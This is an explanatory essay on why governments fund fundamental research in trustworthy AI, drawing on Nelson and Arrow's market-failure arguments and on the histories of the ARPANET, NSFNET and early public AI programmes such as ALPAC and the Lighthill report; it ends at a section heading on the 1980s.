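# Public funding of fundamental research in trustworthy AI: what earlier technologies show and what governments now fund

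## Why governments pay for research, and what counts as trustworthy AI research

Trustworthy AI research is work on making AI systems reliable, safe, secure and understandable, and on testing whether they are. Companies that build AI do much of this research. Governments fund some of the rest through science agencies such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF), defence research agencies such as DARPA, and standards bodies. Governments have long funded AI research. In *Innovation Lightbulb*, the Washington think tank CSIS credits US federal funding with advancing machine learning, neural networks and computer vision before companies built products on them.

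Companies now spend far more on AI than the US federal government does. According to CSIS, the government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in fiscal year 2025, while US private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. The private figure covers more than research, so the two can't be compared directly as research budgets. Still, with this much private investment, public funding needs a justification.

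The standard explanation of why governments pay for research comes from two American economists, Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962. They were writing about research in general, but their argument applies most strongly to fundamental research.

### Fundamental research and its neighbours

Statisticians sort research by its purpose. The OECD's *Frascati Manual* (2015), the handbook used for most national research statistics, defines basic research as work that seeks new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make a new or better product.

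Trials of a finished product mostly fall outside all three. The Estonian Research Council's *Defining Experimental Development* (2019) repeats one of the manual's examples, an air-defence system. Once engineers have shown that the system works, making a trial batch for operational tests is pre-production work, not research and development. If the tests reveal a fault that takes new development to fix, that development counts as "feedback R&D".

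The same distinctions apply to AI. A company is testing when it runs a standard set of safety checks on a new model before release. Studying why models pass such checks and then misbehave in use is research, and it is fundamental if the answer would hold for any company's model.

Taken strictly, the OECD definition would exclude most safety work, which always has a use in view. Nelson came to think it too strict for science generally. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, which revisits his early paper, Nelson (2006) wrote that studying the history of the transistor had ended his belief that basic researchers ignore applications. He argued that most modern science, including computer science, seeks deep understanding with practical problems in mind. It is more useful to define fundamental research as research that seeks general knowledge or methods without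 a specific product in view, whoever may later use them.

### The market-failure argument

Nelson's 1959 paper began with the fact that basic research findings have uses nobody planned for. A firm with a narrow range of products can use few of these findings and may wait years for the ones it can use, so it limits its spending on basic research. Arrow (1962) generalized the argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treating research as the production of information and asking whether competing firms would produce enough of it.

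Arrow thought private firms would invest too little in research, first because its results are uncertain. Nobody can predict what information a given amount of spending will produce. A firm can buy insurance against fire, but insurance against failed research would weaken the incentive to succeed. A large corporation can insure itself by running many small projects, which Arrow called an imperfect solution. Firms therefore pass over risky research even when the expected return would justify it.

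Research also produces spillovers, benefits that go to people or firms other than the one that paid for it. Using a discovery reveals at least part of it, and employees who change jobs take it with them. Arrow imagined a laboratory that finds, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that property owes the laboratory something, as do another inventor who hears the news and tries related metals, and the people who use whatever that inventor finds. A patent law that collected all these payments would be impossibly complex.

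Information is hard to sell even when the buyers are known, because buyers cannot judge what it is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. A patent can solve this problem, but charging for the information is still wasteful because it drives away users who could be supplied at almost no extra cost. In Arrow's account, research is profitable under private enterprise only to the extent that someone restricts the use of its results.

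These problems are greatest for basic research, because its output is used mainly in other people's research. Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body "not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", would have to finance it.

Suppose a method for making AI systems safer costs $10 million to develop, and is worth $4 million to the firm that develops it and $2 million to each of nine other firms. Its total value is 4 + (9 × 2) = $22 million, which is $12 million more than it costs. But the firm would receive only $4 million of that value, $6 million less than it would spend, so it doesn't develop the method.

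The firm would struggle to sell the method to the other nine, because they cannot tell what it is worth without seeing it, and once they have seen it they can copy it. This is true even though the firm needs only $6 million from them, about $670,000 each, or a third of what the method is worth to them. Sharing the cost is also difficult. The finder and any three others would gain just enough to cover it (4 + 3 × 2 = 10), so each of the nine has reason to wait and hope that someone else joins. A patent might make the project worth funding, but any firm that refused the licence would then run less safe systems for no good reason. If the method has only a one-in-two chance of success, the expected total value is $11 million, still above the cost, but the finder's own expected gain falls to $2 million. These figures also leave out the effects on people who are neither firms nor customers.

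Arrow argued that a monopoly gives less incentive to invent than a competitive industry does. If an invention cuts the cost of making a unit from *c* to *c′*, an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry selling *x* units can charge up to *c* − *c′* per unit and earn (*c* − *c′*)*x*. A monopolist sells fewer units, so the same saving is worth less to it. If the invention is large enough to push even the monopoly price below *c*, an outside inventor can collect the full new monopoly profit, while an existing monopolist gains only the increase over its old profit. Nelson had leaned the other way in 1959 because a large firm with many products can use more of its unexpected discoveries, and Arrow acknowledged that a monopolist may find it easier to keep the benefits of an invention. This debate is relevant to AI, where a handful of frontier companies build the most capable general-purpose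 models.

### Is AI safety research undersupplied?

The fullest application of this reasoning to AI is in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Trout asks whether safety research has the features that lead markets to underfund research: high upfront costs and results that others can copy. Some of it does not look like fundamental research. For example, companies have steadily refined the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers, and the improvements go straight into their products. Other work is new and exploratory. The study of how to control useful but untrustworthy AI systems was, by Trout's dating, less than a year old, and many experts want wholly new designs with provable guarantees. For such exploratory work, Trout writes, we should "strongly suspect" undersupply, and public grants "remain essential".

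Trout does not measure the spillovers, so "suspect" is the right word. The paper's evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks is press reports of hurried tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband its team on controlling superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research given higher priority. The experts' preference does not show that the market undersupplies safety research. Trout also works for an AI insurance company, and the paper's main proposal is compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks, with insurers paying for some of the research. That interest does not obviously favour grants, and Trout concedes that insurers would not fund speculative new techniques with no bearing on their clients' existing products.

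In *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences gives much the same reason for its programme. It says that leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, but that the commercial incentive for "foundational, pre-product safety science" is often weaker than the incentive to improve capabilities and products. It calls advances in this science a "global public good". Schmidt Sciences is explaining its own choices, so its account adds little evidence, but it does show that funders other than governments can pay for this research, as Arrow had allowed.

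The case for public funding is weaker where customers notice unreliability, because firms already pay to fix it. Trout gives the example of "hallucination", in which language models state invented things as fact. A customer-service chatbot that makes up a company policy causes trouble at once, unreliability keeps AI out of core banking work, and a company that solved the problem would win business from every rival, so competition should fund the research without public help. This argument considerably reduces the amount of research that taxpayers need to fund. It may apply to cybersecurity, for instance, which CSIS lists with interpretability and privacy as research that offers limited short-term returns to any one company. That seems too sweeping, since customers do notice a break-in.

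Only some research on trustworthy AI lacks a buyer. Customers cannot see whether a company has reduced the chance of a rare disaster, so they will not pay extra for it. Bystanders whom an AI system might harm are not customers. Nobody yet sells the new designs that might come with guarantees. Shared standards can also lack a buyer. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of US support for computing, explains that a technical standard is valuable because everyone uses it, so designing one may not be worth the cost to any single firm. A test of AI safety that all companies and regulators accept would be such a standard.

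Markets can also produce too much research. The National Research Council described firms that spend heavily on slight improvements to take a rival's customers, or on reaching the market six months sooner, when the public gains little from the speed. It judged that underinvestment is still the larger problem overall, but that funders should look more closely at where the money goes. In AI, a race between companies can cause both problems at once, drawing too much money into capabilities and too little into preventing rare failures. The companies' own safety teams do not refute the case for public money because, as the Council pointed out, showing that there will be some research does not show that there will be enough.

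### How public money reaches researchers

Arrow left governments with two problems: how much to spend on research and how to spend it well. For the first, he could only suggest looking at the returns on past research, which economists have since tried to measure. Governments have several instruments for addressing the second.

The NSF mostly gives peer-reviewed grants, for which researchers propose their own projects and other experts choose among them. This suits the early stage of a field, when nobody can rank the lines of inquiry and, as Arrow noted, it is better to start many and drop the weaker ones later. DARPA mostly runs programmes in which a manager steers a set of contracts toward a stated technical goal. A good manager can get scattered teams working on one problem, but the results then depend heavily on the choice of goal. Governments also support institutes, which keep a group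 of researchers on one theme for years, and shared computing for academics who cannot afford their own. The NSF's overview page for AI, *Super Intelligence*, lists both, within a total of over $700 million a year.

Governments can also encourage research through what they buy. Charles Hitch, commenting on Arrow's paper, recalled how the US Army Air Corps bought aircraft before the Second World War. It announced what it wanted, companies built prototypes with their own money, and the winner of the test flights got the production contract. By the early 1960s, a new vehicle could cost $0.5 billion to $2 billion to develop, more than any aircraft company could risk. The Air Force therefore picked a winner from drawings and paid that company's costs plus a fee, which gave companies strong reason to promise too much.

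The value of a grant also depends on who receives it. Nelson came to dislike the phrase "market failure" because it treats universities as a remedy for failing markets and overlooks their own strength, which is that they are much more used to publishing their findings than firms are. He also warned that patents on scientific findings let their owners shut out competing researchers. In the example above, a $10 million public grant produces $22 million of value if all ten firms can use the method, but only $4 million if the recipient keeps it secret.

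### What counts as trustworthy AI research

The US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supplies the list that American programmes most often cite. According to NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a trustworthy system is:

- valid and reliable: it does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing it
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment
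- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or recovers from them
- accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for them
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means
- privacy-enhanced: it protects personal information and people's control over it
- fair, with harmful bias managed

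NIST treats the first item as the basis for the others and warns that the items can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse. NIST is now revising the framework. The European Union uses its own definition of trustworthy AI.

Researchers divide the field by problem. Those who study robustness try to make systems behave correctly in unfamiliar conditions or on inputs designed to cause errors. Interpretability research, called explainability in older programmes, aims to make a system's workings or decisions understandable to people, for example by finding which features of a résumé raise its score in a ranking program. Fairness researchers look for ways to measure and remove bias, much of which comes from training data. Privacy researchers develop ways to train models without exposing personal information.

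Some other areas fit the NIST list less neatly. Formal verification is computer-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including in situations training did not cover. Evaluation researchers study whether a test measures what it is meant to and predicts behaviour in real use. Oversight researchers look for ways to supervise systems whose answers people can no longer check directly.

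These areas have no clear boundaries. For example, a vision system that copes with unfamiliar scenes is more trustworthy, but it is also a better vision system. *Trust Issues*, a Federation of American Scientists study that sorted a sample of 500 NSF grants by hand, describes many of its decisions as judgment calls. Any figure for public spending on trustworthy AI therefore depends on who classified the research.

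Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026. The full text, in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing US law, and agencies need not alter older contracts, grants or regulations. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, so the meaning may change.

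The NSF page dates the agency's investment in "super intelligence research" to the early 1960s. The page uses the term for ordinary AI research, not for its usual meaning of a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. Programme names have changed less, and the same page still lists the National AI Research Institutes. In December 2026, Giella found both terms on State Department and Energy Department pages (*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so anyone searching for federal programmes has to try both.

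## The internet: from a defence research network to a public one

The internet grew out of a managed programme at ARPA, the US defence research agency that became DARPA in 1972. ARPA paid for the first network and for the protocols that later connected separate networks. The NSF then extended the network to universities across the country, and by 1995 commercial carriers had taken over. The transition from defence project to commercial service took almost thirty years, and for the first half of it the big telephone and computer companies showed little interest.

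### ARPA decides to link its computers

In the mid-1960s ARPA was paying for expensive computers at universities and laboratories, but researchers at one site could not use the machines at another. Robert Taylor, the new head of the agency's computing office, needed a separate terminal in his office for each of the three computers he used. In February 1966 he asked ARPA's director, Charles Herzfeld, for money to connect them. In *Networking*, an online history from History of Computer Communications that draws on interviews, Taylor recalls that they talked for about 15 minutes and that Herzfeld then took roughly $1 million from another ARPA project. Herzfeld called the network a gamble in an interview with DARPA (2007). He used to boast that only ARPA and the CIA could provide a million dollars for a good idea in one day.

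Taylor wanted Lawrence Roberts of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to manage the project. Roberts kept refusing until Herzfeld telephoned the laboratory's director, who depended on ARPA for about half of his funds. Most of ARPA's contractors resisted the network too, because they did not want outsiders using their computers. Peer-reviewed grants would probably not have produced the network, since few researchers wanted it enough to propose it.

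Bolt Beranek and Newman, the firm that built the network, wrote *A History of the ARPANET* (1981) for DARPA. It gives the aims as learning how to connect computers and making research more productive by sharing them. The National Research Council calls the popular story that ARPA built the network to survive a nuclear attack a myth, and traces it to Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation, who had studied attack-proof networks a few years earlier. Even *NSFNET*, the final report on the network that the NSF built later, repeats the story. Taylor did tell Herzfeld that a network might keep working when parts of it failed, and that the Defense Department would like this, but this was a selling point rather than the main purpose.

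Roberts submitted his plan on 3 June 1968, and Taylor approved it 18 days later, according to Living Internet's *IPTO*. ARPA invited bids in July and received twelve. IBM and Control Data, two leading computer makers, did not bid. Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, won the contract and started work on 2 January 1969. The Good Science Project argues that a firm suited the job better than a university laboratory because it could carry out a long and elaborate engineering project.

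BBN installed the first node at the University of California, Los Angeles, in September 1969. Three more followed by December, at the Stanford Research Institute, the University of California at Santa Barbara and the University of Utah. Each was a minicomputer the size of a large refrigerator, and an early one cost $82,200, according to the Computer History Museum.

In the network's first four years, ARPA spent about $3.5 million on nodes, and perhaps $10 million in all including the cost of attaching computers, according to History of Computer Communications. The larger figure is little more than 1% of the $833 million that ARPA spent in total over those years.

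### How packet switching works

A telephone call in the 1960s held a line open from start to finish. Computers send data in bursts, so a line held open between two of them would be idle most of the time, and dialling again for each burst took about 20 seconds. Linking every pair of computers directly was also impractical, because *n* computers need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 lines, or 171 for the 19 sites in ARPA's tender. If each site has about three lines and passes on the other sites' traffic, 29 lines are enough.

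The ARPANET nodes did this by packet switching. A node took a message of up to about 8,000 bits from a local computer and cut it into packets of about 1,000 bits, each carrying its destination. It also attached a checksum to each packet, a 24-bit number calculated from the packet's contents. The next node repeated the calculation and acknowledged the packet if the numbers matched. If they did not, it sent no acknowledgement, and the first node sent the packet again. Random damage would go undetected only about once in 17 million times (2²⁴). Every node kept a table of estimated delays to all the others, which it updated from its neighbours' tables, and sent each packet along the route with the shortest estimated delay. The last node put the message back together.

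Baran had worked out much of this at RAND in the early 1960s, and Donald Davies did so separately at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, both with public money. Roberts met Davies's team at a conference in October 1967 and adopted its plan to use much faster lines, at 50 kilobits per second instead of 2.4. The engineers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories were sceptical. Taylor recalled two decades later that some had told him in 1967 that packet switching would not work.

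Public money had not been enough to get Baran's network built. It was planned as an Air Force project, but the new Defense Communications Agency would have had to build it. According to *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Baran and some defence officials thought the agency lacked the skill, and the project did not go ahead. Baran still thought this was the right outcome, because a failed attempt would have made a second one very hard to start.

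### From one network to a network of networks

ARPA had expected researchers to run programs on each other's machines. They did some of that, but electronic mail, which Ray Tomlinson of BBN brought to the network in 1972, proved much more popular. Many sites were still slow to connect their computers, and Roberts's team staged a public demonstration that October partly to push them to connect.

By then Roberts was looking for someone to take over the network, because ARPA had no legal authority to operate a communications service. He later wrote that AT&T, the country's largest telephone company, had declined to take over part of it. Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's protocols, disputed this in *New journal article on IMPs, modems and gateways* (2019), a mailing-list discussion. As far as Cerf knew, ARPA had only invited AT&T to take part, and AT&T had said no.

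Smaller firms were more interested once the network was working. Three BBN employees left to sell a similar service, believing that technology built with public money was public property, but they never raised enough capital. BBN set up its own company, Telenet, with Roberts as president, and sold it to General Telephone in 1979, receiving $13.9 million for the $5.3 million it had invested. The Defense Communications Agency took over the ARPANET in July 1975.

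ARPA was also paying for packet networks that used radio and satellites, which behaved differently from telephone lines. In 1973 Cerf and Robert Kahn began to design a way to connect these networks, and published it in 1974. Their protocols, now called TCP/IP, set a common packet format and address system, and left error recovery to the computers at each end. A network could therefore join without changing how it worked internally. Groups at Stanford, BBN and University College London turned the design into working software under ARPA contracts, and in 1983 TCP/IP replaced the ARPANET's original protocol.

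### The NSF opens the network and hands it over

Only ARPA's contractors could use the ARPANET, and about half of the large research universities had no connection. The NSF began to widen access in 1980 with a grant to plan CSNET, a network open to all computer scientists. In 1986 the NSF linked its five supercomputer centres and a national laboratory for atmospheric research with a backbone network, the NSFNET. Dennis Jennings, who ran the programme, chose TCP/IP because it was an open standard that no company owned and because the ARPANET already used it.

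Traffic overloaded this backbone within a year. In November 1987 the NSF chose Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, to build a faster one with IBM and MCI, a long-distance telephone company. The NSF paid $57.9 million over seven and a half years, and the state of Michigan added $5 million. IBM supplied equipment and software, and MCI supplied lines at reduced rates. Both companies wanted the experience. IBM had been unable to connect its large computers properly to campus networks, which mostly ran TCP/IP, and MCI knew only voice traffic. The new backbone opened in July 1988 at 1.5 megabits per second, 27 times the old speed. The number of networks connected to it grew from 217 that month to more than 50,000 in April 1995.

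Other public efforts went less well. In 1985 the NSF gave DARPA $4 million to install ARPANET nodes at 40 colleges and universities. The ARPANET's military managers took until 1990 to finish, by which time DARPA was closing the network down. Technicians installed some nodes and removed them the same week.

The NSF gave the regional networks start-up money and planned from early on for private companies to take over the costs once there were enough users. Its rules limited the backbone to research and education, so Merit, IBM and MCI set up a separate organization that added a privately owned backbone for commercial traffic in 1991. In 1993 the NSF proposed a new design in which competing carriers would handle national traffic and exchange it at shared access points, as Tech Insider's *Merit Retires NSFNET Backbone Service* describes. Merit shut down the NSFNET backbone in April 1995. The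 NSF's programme director explained in another notice preserved by Tech Insider that the same services were now sold commercially.

### What public money did that firms did not

Companies built networks on their own, drawing little on academic research. In the mid-1980s hundreds of thousands of IBM's employees exchanged mail and files over the company's own network, and by the end of the decade IBM was selling several billion dollars' worth of networking products a year. CompuServe ran a worldwide service for paying customers. The National Research Council thinks the success of these systems was one reason IBM and CompuServe took little interest in the internet.

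ARPA and the NSF could pay for the internet's open protocols because the agencies had no products to protect. Companies did not build a network that nobody owned, and shared standards like its protocols have no single buyer. The group that wrote the ARPANET's first protocols also started the "requests for comments", a series of public technical notes that engineers still use. ARPA paid the University of California at Berkeley to build TCP/IP into its version of Unix, an operating system from Bell Laboratories. Researchers could obtain the source code and change it, and several founders of Sun Microsystems, an early maker of workstations, came from the Berkeley group.

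The programmes also trained people. Taylor brought his contractors' graduate students together at regular meetings, and many of those students led the field in the 1980s. A Merit engineer said that the NSFNET had educated a generation of network specialists. By the time companies had to choose between the internet and a private system, the internet had more users and more people who knew how to run it.

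France's Minitel system complicates this account. Nextgov's *Funding the future* (2026) describes how France gave many households a free terminal in the early 1980s, and millions of people were using it to bank, shop and buy train tickets by the end of the decade. The article groups Minitel with CompuServe and America Online as closed networks that lost to an open one. But Minitel was also a public project, run by the state telephone administration. Private firms could sell services on it, but the administration controlled the network and the terminals. The comparison is therefore better evidence for open standards than for public spending. Openness was not the only difference, since the internet won a mass audience only after CERN, the European physics laboratory, produced the World Wide Web, which appeared in 1991, and a supercomputer centre with NSF funding produced Mosaic, a browser with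 pictures, in 1993.

Ethernet is the main one of the internet's basic technologies that was developed without direct government funding. Xerox created it in the 1970s to connect computers within a building, but its designers drew on a radio network at the University of Hawaii that ARPA had funded.

### The National Research Council's findings

The internet is one of several cases in the National Research Council's 1999 study. The Council found that federal agencies had funded roughly 70 percent of university research in computer science since 1973. Over about the same period, the number of university departments granting doctorates in computing rose from 6 in 1965 to 148 in 1995, and the number of computer science doctorates rose from 19 in 1966 to over 900 in 1995.

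The government's share of the industry's research and development looks much smaller. The government outspent companies three to one in 1950, but by 1979 its share had fallen to 15%. The National Research Council warns that the 15% figure is misleading, because companies spend mostly on development. In the early 1980s the computer industry spent about seven times as much on development as on research, and within research about seven times as much on applied as on basic work. Basic research was therefore about one-eighth of one-eighth, or less than 2%, of the total. Excluding development, the government was still paying for about 40% of computer research.

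These numbers do not show how much of the growth federal money caused. Students also choose fields with good job prospects, and in the 1980s and 1990s about 40% of new computer science doctorates went to students from abroad. However, bachelor's degrees in the field fell from 42,000 in 1986 to 25,000 in 1995 while federal research funding and doctorates both kept rising, which supports the Council's view. Much of that funding paid for graduate students, so it probably raised the number of doctorates, though nobody can say by how much.

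The Council did not try to put a value on the results. It thought doing so would be difficult and perhaps impossible, because the main products are knowledge and trained people, the benefits can take decades to appear, and one advance is often not useful until another is made. It also chose its cases to illustrate what federal funding can do, so they cannot show how often such funding fails. Economists have used other methods to estimate the average return.

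### The "tire tracks" diagrams

Since the mid-1990s the Council and its parent body, the National Academies, have summarised this history in the "tire tracks" diagram, named for the parallel lines that represent each branch of computing. One line shows when universities did research, another when companies did, and a third when products were on sale, with marks where yearly sales passed $1 billion and later $10 billion. Arrows between the lines show where ideas and people moved. Research in universities and companies usually comes decades before the large industry.

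The newest version appears in the National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020). Its supporting table traces the internet from Baran's work at RAND in 1961, through the ARPANET and the adoption of TCP/IP as a standard in 1983, to the congestion-control methods that researchers added from 1988. The new version also has a right-hand side linking computing research to other parts of the economy, such as health care and farming.

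The diagrams are good evidence that computer companies did not invent everything themselves, but much weaker evidence that public money caused the industries. They start with large industries and trace them back to research, so they leave out research that led nowhere. An arrow does not show whether the industry needed the idea or would have found it a few years later. The diagrams also do not show costs. A fairer test would follow all the grants from a given year forward, including those that failed.

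The people who draw and use these charts have a stake in what they show. The Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research, reported a corrected version in 2016 and used the "tire tracks" again in 2025 to argue for federal funding. This stake does not make the history wrong, and the National Academies admit that it is hard to predict which research will prove valuable.

### Security came late

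ARPA's tender set targets for the network's performance. A short message had to arrive in less than half a second on average, even when the network was full. Lost messages and errors had to be very rare. Capacity came third. The tender also asked for protection of each node's software from code local programmers might add, but its table of contents has no heading for defence against intruders. The designers' most important criterion for the connections was that any user or program on one computer could use any program on another, which makes a network harder to secure.

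The network was trustworthy in the ways ARPA had asked for. It detected damaged packets, routed data around broken lines, and kept a failure at one site from spreading to the others. BBN could also replace the software in every node from a single control centre within an hour or two. This made maintenance much easier, but an intruder in the control centre could have used it to take over the whole network.

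Leaving out security was reasonable at first because ARPA decided who could join, and the users were a small group of researchers, many of whom knew each other. That changed as the NSF connected hundreds and then thousands of other networks, but the protocols and much of the software stayed the same.

In November 1988, four months after the new NSFNET backbone opened, Cornell graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled thousands of them. The Morris worm spread on machines running versions of Berkeley Unix, which ARPA's money had helped to make popular. DARPA responded within weeks by funding an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, but the team handled incidents rather than fundamental research. Congress did not pass a law devoted to security research until 2002, when the Cyber Security Research and Development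 Act authorized about $900 million over five years.

The worm exploited flaws in programs on the connected computers, so a more secure network design would not have stopped it by itself. Research on finding such flaws before release would have been more useful. The network's protocols also had security weaknesses, which became harder to fix as the internet grew. The Defense Department ran the ARPANET in 1983 and could make every site change protocols, but by 1995 there were more than 50,000 networks and nobody was in charge of them all.

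The internet's history therefore suggests that governments should fund research on trustworthiness while a technology is still an experiment. ARPA could have afforded to fund security research alongside the network, since the whole project took 1% of its budget. It could have done so without making the first sites use the results. Strict security rules in 1969 might have driven away sites that were already reluctant to join, and nobody then could have predicted most of the later attacks. The results would have been needed by 1987 at the latest, when the NSF asked for a network that people could depend on every day. Research that takes five to ten years would have had to start between 1977 and 1982, before the ARPANET switched to TCP/IP.

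## Artificial intelligence: fifty years of uneven public support

AI took longer to pay off than the internet did, and governments supported it less steadily. Between the late 1950s and 2012, they expanded and then cut its funding several times, often after researchers had promised more than they could deliver.

AI research began with private money. The National Research Council traces the field to Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, who described a chess-playing computer in 1950, and to a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Shannon proposed the workshop with Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and two young mathematicians, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, and the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for it. IBM soon lost interest, and in about 1960 an internal company report argued against broad support for AI.

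### The perceptron and ARPA's laboratories

By then the armed forces were paying for AI research. The Air Force, through RAND, supported the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems using rules of thumb. Defence agencies also funded the first experiments with neural networks, as Nextgov notes. The best known was the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory developed with money from the Office of Naval Research and demonstrated in 1958.

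A perceptron learns to sort its inputs into two groups. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. After a wrong output, it adjusts the weights. The press reported that the navy expected such machines to walk, talk and be conscious of themselves, but a single perceptron can't learn some very simple rules. One such rule is to output yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *t*, the perceptron needs *w*₁ > *t* and *w*₂ > *t* to output yes for either input alone, and *t* ≥ 0 to output no when both are off. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t* ≥ *t*, so it also outputs yes when both are on. Minsky and Seymour Papert published this result and harder ones in 1969. Networks with several layers can represent the rule, but nobody then had a good way to train them, and most funders lost interest.

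ARPA put far more money into programs that reasoned with symbols and rules. In 1957 McCarthy and Minsky had started their project at MIT with one room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In exchange, they agreed to supervise some of the six mathematics graduate students supported by a military-funded laboratory there. After ARPA opened its computing office in 1962, one MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. ARPA also built up large groups at Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon) and Stanford, and later at the Stanford Research Institute. Its managers chose laboratories they trusted and mostly let the researchers there decide what to study.

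Some of the results were useful well outside AI. McCarthy's programming language LISP managed a computer's memory automatically, a technique that later languages such as Java adopted. A Stanford team, funded first by NASA and then by ARPA, spent almost ten years on DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. For certain classes of molecule, it did this about as well as expert chemists. A successor, MYCIN, helped doctors diagnose blood infections, and its developers wrote another program to show users the basis of its reasoning. This was interpretability research in the 1970s, though it was much easier than explaining a neural network because people had written MYCIN's rules.

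### ALPAC and machine translation

Machine translation was the first part of AI to lose its public funding. Georgetown University and IBM translated a few selected Russian sentences in 1954, and the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSF then supported research for about a decade. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, to advise the three agencies. ALPAC published its findings in *Language and Machines* (1966).

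The committee had evidence on quality, cost and demand. In one study, scientists read Russian papers in three versions: a human translation, the raw output of the Air Force's computer system, and that output after a person had corrected it. The table compares the two machine versions with the human one.

| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
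| Physics, corrected | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Corrected machine translation cost the Air Force about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside translators charged $33. A federal translation service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, though the same text usually has more words in English than in Russian. The Air Force system took an average of 109 days per document, while the federal service promised 50 pages in 15 days. In a typical month the service used only about 300 of its 4,000 translators, and ALPAC concluded that there was no shortage of translators.

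ALPAC wanted the government to fund computational linguistics as a science, and did not recommend ending research. In a supplement, Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year for four or five centres. He wrote it because some people feared that the report alone would end support for the whole subject. Substantial US funding for machine translation nevertheless stopped for about twenty years, according to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996). In *Machine Translation Resurrected*, Lehmann recalled that the NSF gave the subject no further attention until 1985, though he was not a neutral witness because he ran one of the affected projects, at the University of Texas.

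The cut was less sudden than is often assumed. Georgetown's funding had ended in 1963, three years before the report, and the Texas project lasted until 1975. Hutchins also calculates that the government had spent about $12 million to $13 million on American translation research, rather than the $20 million ALPAC gave. ALPAC's figure included conferences, a linguistics project and probably a good deal of computer equipment.

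ALPAC was right about the quality of the translations. Its main mistake was to judge machine translation only by its use to American agencies reading Russian, ignoring trade and other languages. It also compared systems working on unprepared scientific text with the 1954 demonstration, whose sentences the developers had picked, and presented the difference as a lack of progress. The United States lost expertise in handling many languages while research continued in Europe and Japan.

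### The Lighthill report

Britain's best-known review of AI used much weaker evidence. The Science Research Council had helped to fund a large AI department at Edinburgh in the 1960s, and by the early 1970s it was worried about the results, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). Members of the department were also fighting among themselves. The council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who had never worked on AI, for an outsider's opinion. The council published his survey with comments from four other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

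Lighthill spent two months reading and corresponding with about fifty researchers. He ran no tests and collected no figures on costs. McCarthy pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but no specific papers. Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that consisted mainly of building robots. He found respectable if disappointing progress in automation and in the models. He thought the robot work had achieved so little that AI might not be a single field.

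Lighthill's main technical argument was about what he called the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten choices at each step, it must consider a million possible plans to look six steps ahead, and a trillion to look twelve. A computer a million times faster could look only six steps further. Programs such as DENDRAL avoided this problem by using detailed human knowledge of one subject, so Lighthill doubted that general methods would work. The problem was real, but he underestimated how much of this knowledge programs could learn for themselves.

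An overview in the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Robotics and language research lost the most. Edinburgh's robot, Freddy, could by then assemble a toy car from a heap of parts, the kind of coordination Lighthill had called out of reach. The next major effort began with a 1982 review, which led to the inclusion of AI in the government's Alvey computing programme.

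It is uncertain how much the Lighthill report contributed to the slowdown. *What is science for?* (2020), which reinterprets the episode, notes that many people have considered the report a major cause. But the council already had doubts when it commissioned the report, and the Royal Society raises the question of how independent the review was. The report may have given the council a reason to do what it was already inclined to do.

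The report also affected the United States, where Congress had restricted the Defense Department in 1969 to research with a direct military use. A Defense Department panel raised some of the same questions as Lighthill, and DARPA moved money out of robotics. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, but funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford University hardly fell. People often call this period the first "AI winter", a name that fits Britain better than America. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, disputes the name because the research community grew steadily through the 1970s.

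### Two large programmes of the 1980s

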